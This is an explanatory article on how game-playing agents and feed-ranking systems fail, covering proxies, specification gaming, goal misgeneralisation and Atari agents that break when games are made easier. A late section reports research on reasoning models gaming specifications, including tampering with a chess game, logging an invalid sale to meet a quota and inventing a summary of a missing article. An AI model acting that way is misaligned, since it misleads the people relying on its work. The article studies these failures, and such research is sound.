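# Limitations of AI in games and social media feeds: where the systems fail and why people misread them

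## How game-playing agents and feeds are trained, and how they can fail

Game-playing agents and feed ranking systems are both products of machine learning, in which programs improve from data or experience instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A game-playing agent chooses actions in a game. A feed ranking system selects and orders the posts or videos a person sees on a service such as X, TikTok or YouTube. Engineers build both to raise a number, such as the score or win rate in a game, or the clicks, replies or minutes watched in a feed.

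IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional, four games to one at Go, a far larger game than chess. Specialists had expected play at that level to be at least ten years away, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026). Social media feeds changed over some of the same years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes how feeds gradually shifted from showing only posts by followed accounts, to carrying posts that users shared with one another, to showing posts that software selects by predicting what each user will respond to.

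Game-playing agents and feeds share three kinds of failure. A system can improve on the metric it is trained on while the outcome people care about stays the same or gets worse. It can fail when it is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. It can also seem more capable than it is, in which case the error is in people's judgment of the system.

### Learning a game from reward

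Many of the best-known game-playing agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The observation is the information the program receives about the game at a given moment, and the policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the observation is the three-by-three board and an action is a mark in an empty square. A designer might set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a draw, without telling the program which moves are good.

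One way to learn from so little is to keep a table with an entry for every possible board, each entry being an estimate of the chance of winning from there. Won boards get 1, lost and drawn boards get 0, and every other board starts at 0.5. On its turn the program usually picks the move that leads to the highest entry, with an occasional random move so that it meets boards it would otherwise never see. After each ordinary move it corrects the earlier estimate in the light of the later one:

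V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimate for the earlier board, V(s′) is the estimate for the board after it, and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. If α is 0.1, the program's first win raises the estimate for the board just before the winning move from 0.5 to 0.55. When a later game passes through the board before that one, its estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over many games, the results affect estimates all the way back to the opening moves.

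Chess and Go have far too many positions to store in a table, so their programs use a neural network, a large adjustable function that estimates the value of new positions from those used in training. This makes gaps in the program's learning harder to spot. A table entry still at its starting value shows that the program has learned nothing about that position, but a network returns a number for any board, including boards unlike any it trained on.

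The program also needs opponents. In self-play, the agent trains on games against copies of itself, so its opponents improve at the same pace. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, began with random settings in its network and learned from its own games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that an agent that plays only its current self can overfit, adapting so closely to its training partner that it plays badly against anyone else. For example, if the copies never open in a side square, the agent gets little practice at replying to that move.

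Strong programs also use search. Plaat describes the classic design as a search function that looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function that scores each position. In noughts and crosses, a program can look ahead to the end of every game. The older search method, minimax, tries all moves and assumes that the opponent will always pick the best reply. Go has too many continuations for that, so since 2006 its programs have relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some lines of play and deliberately skips others. AlphaZero's network guides the sampling with two outputs. The first is a probability for each move, which narrows the moves to examine. The second is an expected result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win, which lets the search stop before the game is over. Search can correct a bad estimate only if it reaches a position that reveals the error.

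### From posts to an ordered feed

The simplest feed lists posts from the accounts a person follows in reverse-chronological order, which requires no machine learning. A ranked feed has to choose from much more material, and the large platforms do this in broadly the same way. X is a convenient example because it published the code of its For You feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and the accompanying documentation describes the stages (X, 2026).

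When someone opens the app, the software fetches their recent likes, replies and other actions, along with the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidates for the feed, some from followed accounts and others from a search across the whole platform. The search turns the person and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the person's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, platforms typically cut the pool to a few hundred candidates because the slower step that follows would otherwise keep the user waiting.

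In that step, a trained model estimates how likely the person is to take each of several actions on each candidate post. X lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post and following its author, as well as tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The model learns from records of how people responded to earlier posts, such as whether they replied. It uses very little psychology. In effect, it estimates how similar users responded to similar posts, and past behaviour is by far the most useful guide to both kinds of similarity.

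The predictions then go into one sum:

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ · P(k | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the post, and k runs over the possible actions. P(k | u, i) is the predicted probability that user u will take action k on seeing post i. The weight wₖ sets how much that action counts, with positive values for actions such as liking and negative ones for blocking or reporting. The recorded actions are collectively called engagement, which also includes watch time. A video service may replace the probability in this formula with expected minutes watched.

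The order of posts can depend heavily on the weights, as an example with invented numbers shows. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report. Post B has chances of 4%, 3% and 0.2%. With weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a report, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.24, so B ranks higher. If the weight of a reply is cut to 1, A scores 0.06 and B scores −0.03, so A ranks higher, even though the predictions about the user are the same. People at the company choose the weights, as Facebook's staff did in 2018, and platforms change them frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out.

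The feed sorts posts mostly by score. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a user who often responds to one author could get a screen full of that author's posts. To prevent this, the software lowers the scores of posts from repeated authors. A final check removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

The learned part of such a feed is therefore a predictor, trained to be accurate. The feed starts to favour engagement afterwards, when the software sorts posts by the sum. Users then react to what they see, and their reactions can become data for the next round of training.

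### Proxies and preferences

A game of noughts and crosses ends in a result that both players accept. Because the rules define winning, a designer can reward the program for exactly that, and anyone can check the program by playing it. Many video games award points along the way, and a program can earn points without finishing the race or level. A social media feed has no agreed result. Its owner may want advertising revenue, contented users who come back, and perhaps some civic good, while its users may want news, company or ten minutes' distraction.

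In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson (2025) describes four choices designers must make: how intensely to involve users, how narrowly to fit posts to one person's interests, how much unfamiliar material to mix in, and how far to favour recent posts. All four involve hard trade-offs. For example, posts that many people like tend to be ones that few people love. Intense experiences, pleasant or not, tend to end a session sooner, which helps explain why a service that maximises viewing time leans towards undemanding videos. Unlike noughts and crosses, where three in a row wins, feed design has no rule that defines the best combination of settings.

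Even a company that has decided what it wants has no good way to measure how showing one post at a given moment affects revenue or contentment months later, whereas it can record a click immediately. Feeds are therefore trained to increase engagement, a measurable proxy for what their makers or users want.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Simple arithmetic shows one reason. Suppose the engagement m that a post attracts is the sum of its real worth to the user, g, and an unrelated part, e, which might be idle curiosity or a misleading headline. Suppose also that g and e vary independently and follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Among posts with engagement m, the average real worth is then m/2. Picking the top scorers still beats picking at random, but on average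 only half of the apparent gain is real worth. The problem is worse when someone can easily inflate e, or when the things that raise e also lower g, because engagement can then rise while real worth falls. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of online advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus. Clicks on advertisements are so rare that the system counts a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and the data doesn't record the disgust of the rest.

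Platforms reply that what people do is better evidence of what they want than what they say. In economics, a revealed preference is what a person seems to want, judging by their behaviour, and a stated preference is what they say they want when asked. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that inferring preferences from behaviour can fail even for a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

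In their model, a person goes through a stream of items, and an impulsive self reacts to each one first. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive self and the person moves on to the next without deciding anything. Otherwise, a reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a fixed chance that the reflective self has had enough and gets nothing from further items. If p is zero, the person leaves at that moment, so longer sessions do mean happier users and revealed preference works. If p is above zero, the person can keep scrolling past that moment, and the expected number of surplus items is p/(1 − p), which is one if p is 0.5 and nine if p is 0.9. These views raise the platform's figures even though the person, on reflection, did not want them.

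This argument assumes that people's reflective preferences are their real ones, which is debatable. A tired person may be right to want silly videos. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that appealing to impulse is not always harmful and that the effect depends on the content. Stated preferences are also an imperfect measure, because people consider how their answers will make them look and do not always predict what they will enjoy. Still, the model shows that session length alone cannot establish whether users are better off.

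Users can try to correct a system's estimate of their preferences by behaving differently, but this takes self-control. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses a case with two kinds of item. If one kind holds a user's attention for ten minutes at a time, and the other, which the user values more and always accepts, holds it for two, a system that maximises time will keep offering the ten-minute kind until the user accepts it less than one time in five. A "not interested" button requires less self-control, provided that the ranking formula gives it enough weight.

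### Changed conditions and misplaced trust

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used. Suppose the noughts-and-crosses program has trained only against an opponent who always opens in the centre. When an opponent opens in the corner, the table entries it looks up are still at their starting value of 0.5, so it plays more or less at random, despite its excellent win rate in training. A feed has the same problem when a parent hands a phone to a child, or when news breaks that is unlike anything in last month's records. The feed also causes some of the shift, because people who make posts and videos learn what the ranking favours and change what they make.

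A high score in training or on a test shows performance, which is what the system did under those conditions. Competence is an ability that holds when the conditions vary. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) takes the distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky and defines competence as underlying knowledge, which need not show in behaviour. Nobody can look up a program's knowledge directly, so researchers usually test for it by changing the conditions.

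A system can also fail at a task despite having the underlying ability. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they may drop things because their hands are clumsy. Similarly, a program can fail because of how it is tested, for instance when the board is presented in a format it handles badly. Firestone therefore asks for comparisons that put humans and machines under similar constraints before anyone draws conclusions from a failure.

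Success can mislead just as easily. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a newsletter essay on test scores, describes a system that classified skin cancers well partly because photographs of malignant tumours more often had a ruler in them. This is shortcut learning, or reliance on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. Spectators can seldom detect it. They also tend to infer other abilities from one visible skill. This is reasonable with people, since someone who plays brilliant chess can almost certainly explain the rules, spot a missing piece and adjust to a variant that a friend proposes. A program may play brilliant chess without being able to do these other things.

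A feed can seem competent even when surprisingly few of its recommendations succeed. The Knight First Amendment Institute reported in 2023 that users on most platforms engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and that even on TikTok the figure was only a little over 5%. People no doubt enjoyed reading some of the other posts without clicking. Still, this kind of prediction is accurate about crowds but rather poor about individuals. A user who sees two uncannily apt videos in an evening may well conclude that the feed knows them, and many folk theories (users' informal beliefs about how a system works) start this way.

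## Agents that earn points without doing the task

An agent rewarded for its score in a video game can sometimes raise that score in ways the designers did not intend. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking, and the best-known example is a boat race. At other times the reward is right, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. In a new setting, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and the best-known example is a simple platform game.

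### A boat race scored by targets

Most people who play the video game CoastRunners try to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on this score. Its staff had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

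In a boat-racing game, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still 20% higher on average than that of human players, so someone who saw only the score could have mistaken it for an excellent racer.

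A made-up example shows how an agent can earn more points by circling than by racing. Suppose each target is worth 10 points, the course takes 90 seconds and passes 20 targets, and play stops at the finish line or after three minutes. Finishing the race earns 200 points. If a circle in the lagoon takes ten seconds and hits three targets, the agent can complete 18 circles in three minutes and earn 540 points.

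In this example, adding a bonus for finishing doesn't make the agent race. With a bonus of more than 70 points, the best plan is to circle for the first 90 seconds and then complete the course just before time runs out. Awarding points for each target only once works better, since the lagoon is then worth 30 points in total. People also adapt to scoring rules, as publishers did when Facebook changed its ranking in 2018.

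DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. OpenAI's own account is that they were simply how the game kept score. The mathematics is the same in either case. Extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means, leaving aside any discount for delay, that they take this form:

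bonus = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ assigns a fixed value to every situation, such as the distance already covered along the course. An agent that moves from s to s′ gains the difference between their values, and loses the same amount if it moves back. A boat that returns to its starting point therefore gains nothing, however many times it circles. In CoastRunners, the boat gained points from the targets on every circuit and never lost them.

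### A coin that always lay at the end

CoinRun is a platform game that researchers built to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes levels in which the character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and touching any obstacle in between is fatal. The agent earns a reward only for collecting the coin, so the reward exactly matches the game's stated aim.

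Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 game levels with a coin at the right-hand end, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When they tested it on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place, the agent generally ignored the coin and navigated competently to the right-hand end. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same actions and the same reward, so training did not favor one goal over the other.

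The raw success rate hides this failure, because an agent that is only heading right will often bump into the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that picked at random among three rightward moves got it almost as often, in 55.50%. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and found that their agent's rewards barely changed.

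The agent might have learned to head for the wall that always stood beside the coin, rather than to go right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it had learned to go right. But a second learned part of the agent, which estimated future reward, gave its highest values just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. This part had learned a different proxy for the coin from the part that chose the agent's actions.

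Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that more variation reduced it further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

A little variation in the training levels is not always enough to teach an agent the right goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that could tell the right goal from the wrong one. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough. Rare exceptions have so little effect because an agent loses little reward by ignoring them. If the two goals differ in one training level in a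 hundred, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1% of the reward available in training, but it could lose nearly all of the reward in a setting where the goals always differ.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy in which software picks the levels an agent practices further. It picks them by regret, the gap between the best possible reward and what the agent actually gets. An agent with the wrong goal does badly on the levels that expose it, so those levels come up more often. The most advanced version, which could calculate the best possible reward, still worked when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. A version that had to estimate the best possible reward did worse than ordinary training in one of the games.

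It is hard to predict which of two goals an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) took agents through more than 100 different training sequences in mazes, but found that shape usually counted for more than colour. They also found that preferences from a first stage of training could persist after a second stage with a different goal.

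### A wrong reward and an ambiguous one

Both agents were skilled at something nobody had asked for, but for different reasons. The feedback in CoastRunners was wrong because it rewarded circling, while the feedback in CoinRun was correct but incomplete because it fitted more than one goal. A simple way to tell these causes apart is to check the reward when the behaviour goes wrong. The boat's reward was high because it circled, whereas the CoinRun agent's reward fell when the coin moved.

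Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation need different remedies. More varied courses would only have made the boat agent better at finding targets. In CoinRun, a larger reward for the coin would not have helped, because the agent would still have earned it by going right. Monitoring the reward under new conditions exposes goal misgeneralisation, but it cannot expose specification gaming, because the reward itself is wrong.

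Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent remains capable of the intended task but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent has desires. In one of their examples, an agent earned reward by visiting colored spheres in the right order, which it learned to do by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was incompetence rather than goal misgeneralisation. When they replaced the partner with one that chose the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully from penalty to penalty and scored far worse than random movement would have, even though its observations included those penalties. Goal misgeneralisation is closely related to shortcut learning, which also affects agents that play the Atari game Pong.

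### Whether careful design is enough

Both failures look like designers' errors. Someone at OpenAI could have read the scoring rules more closely, and anyone who sees the CoinRun result can think of moving the coin. Shah and colleagues also concede that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. The agent that followed its partner is better evidence because they found that failure in an existing system.

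An error of this kind is often easy to correct once someone has spotted it, but much harder to spot beforehand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that designers choose a reward that works in the situations they think of, and then the agent meets others. Shah and colleagues give an example that would be easy to miss. Their agent earned points for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem, but a designer would have had to realise that episode length mattered.

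Studies of how experts design rewards also give cause for concern. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research groups that described how they had designed rewards for self-driving cars had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car behaved acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues observed experts designing rewards and found that they tended to judge each action in each situation separately, whereas learning algorithms maximise the total reward. The scoring in CoastRunners has this weakness, because rewarding each target is sensible and the problem appears only when one adds up the points the boat earns by going in circles.

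There is also a mathematical limit on what care can achieve. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. The expected total for a policy π is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ N(s, a) · R(s, a)

A policy's total reward is the sum of N(s, a) × R(s, a) over all situations and actions. N(s, a) is how often the policy leads to action a in situation s, with later occasions counting for less if the designer discounts them, and R(s, a) is the reward each time. If two nontrivial reward functions rank policies differently, and the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, some small change in these frequencies will raise one total and lower the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem that, in this case, the only unhackable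 proxies are trivial ones and those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

This result shows only that a harmful improvement exists, and a particular agent may never find it. With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. But the risk can grow as agents improve. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that past certain capability thresholds, agents changed their behaviour and the true reward dropped sharply. A boat agent not skilled enough to time the targets might have followed the course and passed every test.

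### Language models with a score to reach

OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Developers of language models now use such feedback routinely, often to train a reward model, a program that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. These predictions are themselves a proxy for what people prefer. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs made up of a good answer and one that exploited a weakness in scoring. Each model chose the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs on average. For one type of exploit, one model chose the good answer in only 21% of pairs, when guessing would have given 50%.

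Reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before answering, also learn from tasks that software can check, such as programming exercises. A 2025 report by Bondarenko and colleagues found that reasoning models told to win at chess sometimes tampered with the game. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites that report and covers eight other settings. In one, a model had to record sales and could reach its quota only by logging an invalid one. In another, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and some models made up a summary of the missing article. Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

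The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of gaming rose in all four, by 32% to 170%. An explicit instruction not to use the particular exploit lowered the rate for nearly every model but did not eliminate gaming, and outside a test, a developer would seldom know which exploit to forbid. The researchers acknowledge that some of the settings may have been ambiguous about what counted as correct behaviour.

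Other results give more support to the case for careful work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which still completed more than 85% of the tasks. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, advises against pooling rates from different tests because they offer different opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this. In its 21 text games with deliberate loopholes, how often a model exploited one kind of loophole did not predict how it would behave with another.

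## Atari agents that fail when the game gets easier

An agent can do exactly what its designers want in a game, and do it better than most people, yet fail when someone makes the game easier. Researchers have found many examples in games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. These games have been a standard test of reinforcement learning for more than a decade, and some of the first claims that learned agents were superhuman were based on results in them.

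### What a superhuman score means

In 2015, DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen image and the score, and played many of them about as well as a professional games tester. Five years later, the company's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, it averaged 790 points, compared with a human average of 30.5 (*Agent57*, 2020).

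Raw points are hard to compare across games, because a perfect result in Boxing is 100 and a good one in Asterix is close to a million. Researchers therefore use the human-normalised score:

HNS = (A − R) / (H − R)

A is the agent's average score, R is the average score of a player that presses buttons at random, and H is the average score of a human expert. On the normalised scale, random play scores 0, the expert scores 1, and anything above 1 counts as superhuman. Random play earns 1.7 points in Breakout, so Agent57's normalised score there is 788.7 divided by 28.8, or about 27. Its normalised score in Bowling is about 1.7.

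The formula does not account for how much an agent has practiced. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) shows that after a billion frames of training, Agent57 averaged about 3,100 points in the game Alien, less than half the human figure. It reached about 253,000 after 90 billion frames, which is more than 47 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. A later agent, MEME, passed 41,000 after 200 million frames, or 39 days of play.

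The formula also doesn't measure how well an agent plays when the game changes. Researchers normally train and test an agent on the same game, so a high score could mean that it learned something general about bouncing a ball or only something that works on that exact screen.

### Editing a game while it runs

To test what agents had learned, a 2025 study used a tool called HackAtari to make games easier. Harder games would be a poor test, because people do worse at those too. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, and one easier variation stops all the cars. Someone who has learned to dodge moving cars should have no trouble with stopped ones, so an agent that does have trouble probably learned something else.

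Atari games run on modern computers inside an emulator, software that imitates the console. The game keeps its current state, such as positions, colours and remaining lives, in a small working memory. The tool HackAtari overwrites selected values in that memory during play, while the rest of the game's program runs as before. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced it with 50 variations on 16 games, and by 2025 there were more than 200 variations. The method can change only what is in memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) points out that HackAtari can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo but cannot move the ladders.

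The 2025 study tested DQN and three of its descendants, along with agents trained by PPO and IMPALA, two other widely used methods. It also tested several agents that receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. Agent57 was not included. All the agents had trained only on the original games, and most of the agents had trained for 200 million frames. With no further training, they then played 17 games with one to four variations each, 30 times per version.

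### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In Pong, two paddles move up and down and bat a ball between them until one side has 21 points. The agent controls the right-hand paddle, and a simple program inside the game controls the left-hand one, which follows the ball's height with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of more than 99% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore return the ball by keeping its paddle level with the opponent's, without watching the ball as a person would. The opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable guide, since the ball flickers on the screen.

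The researchers noticed this because they had built an agent whose decisions people can read. The agent lists the objects on the screen, works out relations between them, such as distances, and chooses a move with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

They then made the opponent invisible, though it kept playing. Both the readable agent and ordinary agents trained on screen images fell to about the level of random play.

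Another variation, called "lazy enemy", keeps the opponent visible but stops its paddle after each shot until the agent has hit the ball back. Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 60 and it reaches the agent's side at height 20. In the original game, the opponent's paddle would also have moved to about 20, but in this variation it stays at 60, so an agent that copies its position misses the ball. In the 2025 study, DQN went from winning by an average of 19 points to losing by 15, even though an opponent that stands still should be easier to beat.

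Delfosse and colleagues also trained their readable agent with no information about the opponent, and it learned to play both the original game and the version with the hidden opponent. This is good evidence that relying on the opponent's paddle caused the failure.

The Pong result is a clear case of shortcut learning. Following the paddle earned almost the same reward in training as following the ball, so training gave the agent little push towards using the ball. *HackAtari* equates this with goal misgeneralisation, the failure of the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin. It is simpler to describe the Pong agent as pursuing the right result with the wrong cue, though one could also say that its goal was to stay level with the other paddle.

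### Maps of what an agent looks at

Before these tests, researchers could check what an agent was attending to with a saliency map, or importance map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice of action. One way to make such a map is to blur a small patch of the image and measure how much the agent's output changes. These maps had not revealed that the agents would fail.

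In Pong, the maps for DQN and PPO agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. The maps may well have been accurate, since all three objects could have influenced the agents' actions. But a map shows only where the important information is, not how the agent uses it. A highlight on the opponent's paddle might mean that the agent is aiming its shots away from the opponent, as a good player would, or that it is copying the opponent's position.

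Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had already warned about this in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They proposed turning each explanation into a prediction about what the agent will do when something in the game changes. After testing three types of saliency map on Atari games, they concluded that the maps are better for exploring possible explanations than for establishing one. In Pong, if the agent plays by following the ball, it should cope with a motionless opponent, but DQN did not.

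### How people did on the same games

To check that its variations were easier for people, the 2025 study also recruited participants online and assigned each of them one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original game for 15 minutes, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The main text counts 134 participants, while the appendix says that 160 finished and 128 remained after exclusions. Either count gives only about nine people per game.

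People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, and rose a lot in 11 of them. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. The table shows average scores, excluding unusually high and low results, in six games before and after the change.

| Game | Change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stops after its shot | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
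| Kangaroo | Monkeys and coconuts removed | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest | Enemies removed | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball coloured red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

IMPALA coped best of the agents trained on screen images, but even its performance fell by more than 50% in 10 of the 15 games. The others did worse. The study measures the fall by comparing each player with itself:

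change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M and M′ are the player's scores before and after the change, and R and R′ are the scores of random play in the same two versions. A result of −100% means the player has dropped to the level of random play. The published averages give a change of about −86% for DQN in Pong.

People still lost badly in the easier version of Pong, despite a change of about +55%. They lost the original game by 15 points and the easier one by 12, and with so few players, even that improvement could be chance. The result is much clearer in Kangaroo and Freeway, where people's scores rose well beyond the margin of error while DQN's fell almost to nothing.

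An agent's score can also fall a long way and still be well above a person's. IMPALA lost three-quarters of its points in Breakout when the paddle and ball turned red, but the 76 it still scored was more than twice the expert's 30.5. This helps explain why its average human-normalised score across all the variations stayed superhuman despite so many large falls. The average is accurate, but someone who read only the average would not learn that IMPALA scored zero in Kangaroo once the hazards were gone.

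### Whether the comparison is fair

People came to these games with knowledge from everyday life, for example that a parked car will not run them over. They also read a description of the game's aim and controls, while the agents had to work everything out from the reward. One sample page of instructions says that all the cars are stopped, so some participants may have known what had changed. People could also keep learning during the 15 minutes of the variation, whereas the agents' training had ended. Participants always played the variation second, when they had had more practice.

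All this makes the study weak evidence that people learn better than agents from the same experience. It matters less when judging whether a superhuman score shows human-like understanding of a game, because that understanding includes the knowledge people bring to the game. Extra practice also cannot explain why an agent that had scored thousands of points in Kangaroo scored almost none when the dangers disappeared.

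Another objection is that an easier game may still look unfamiliar. The agents had trained on one fixed version of each game, so they had no chance to learn which details could change. In Breakout, the PPO agent averaged 391 points in the original and 413 when all the bricks were red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. The agent received the screen in shades of grey, so the new colours changed the brightness of the two objects it most needed to see. It may have known how to play but failed to recognise the ball. In Firestone's terms, this would be a failure of performance, but not necessarily of competence.

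Agents fail at Kangaroo for a different reason. The player, a mother kangaroo, is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her baby. Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in total than climbing, so agents tend to stay there and punch. Once the monkeys are gone, an agent that has learned only to punch them has no way to score. This is specification gaming, like the boat that circled for targets. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the baby, their readable agent completed the level.

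A fall in score therefore doesn't show why an agent failed. The study attributes the falls to a consistent reliance on shortcuts, a stronger claim than the scores alone can support. The evidence is strong in Pong, where researchers identified the cue and removed it. In most of the other games, they have shown that the agent fails without showing why. Freeway is especially puzzling. With the cars stopped on the road, IMPALA averaged 35 crossings and PPO about 8. With the cars stopped at the edge of the screen, IMPALA averaged 11 and PPO 39. Either result would be hard to predict from their scores in the original game, which were 33 for IMPALA and 31 for PPO.

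Some of the variations also may not make the game easier. The Bank Heist variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, but awards more points per bank. All five image-trained agents tested on it scored zero, but people also did slightly worse than in the original game.

Most of the agents in the study are old. DQN dates from 2015, PPO from 2017 and IMPALA from 2018. The study also tested i-DQN, a descendant of DQN published in 2025, which failed in much the same way, losing the changed version of Pong by 18 points. But the study does not show how Agent57 would have done, let alone general models that apply knowledge from elsewhere to unfamiliar games.

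### Describing objects and varying the games

If an agent fails because it cannot recognise a red ball, one remedy is to give it a list of objects instead of an image. In the 2025 study, colour changes had very little effect on agents that received such lists. Readable agents with decision trees lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game worked still caused large losses, so failing to recognise objects was only part of the problem.

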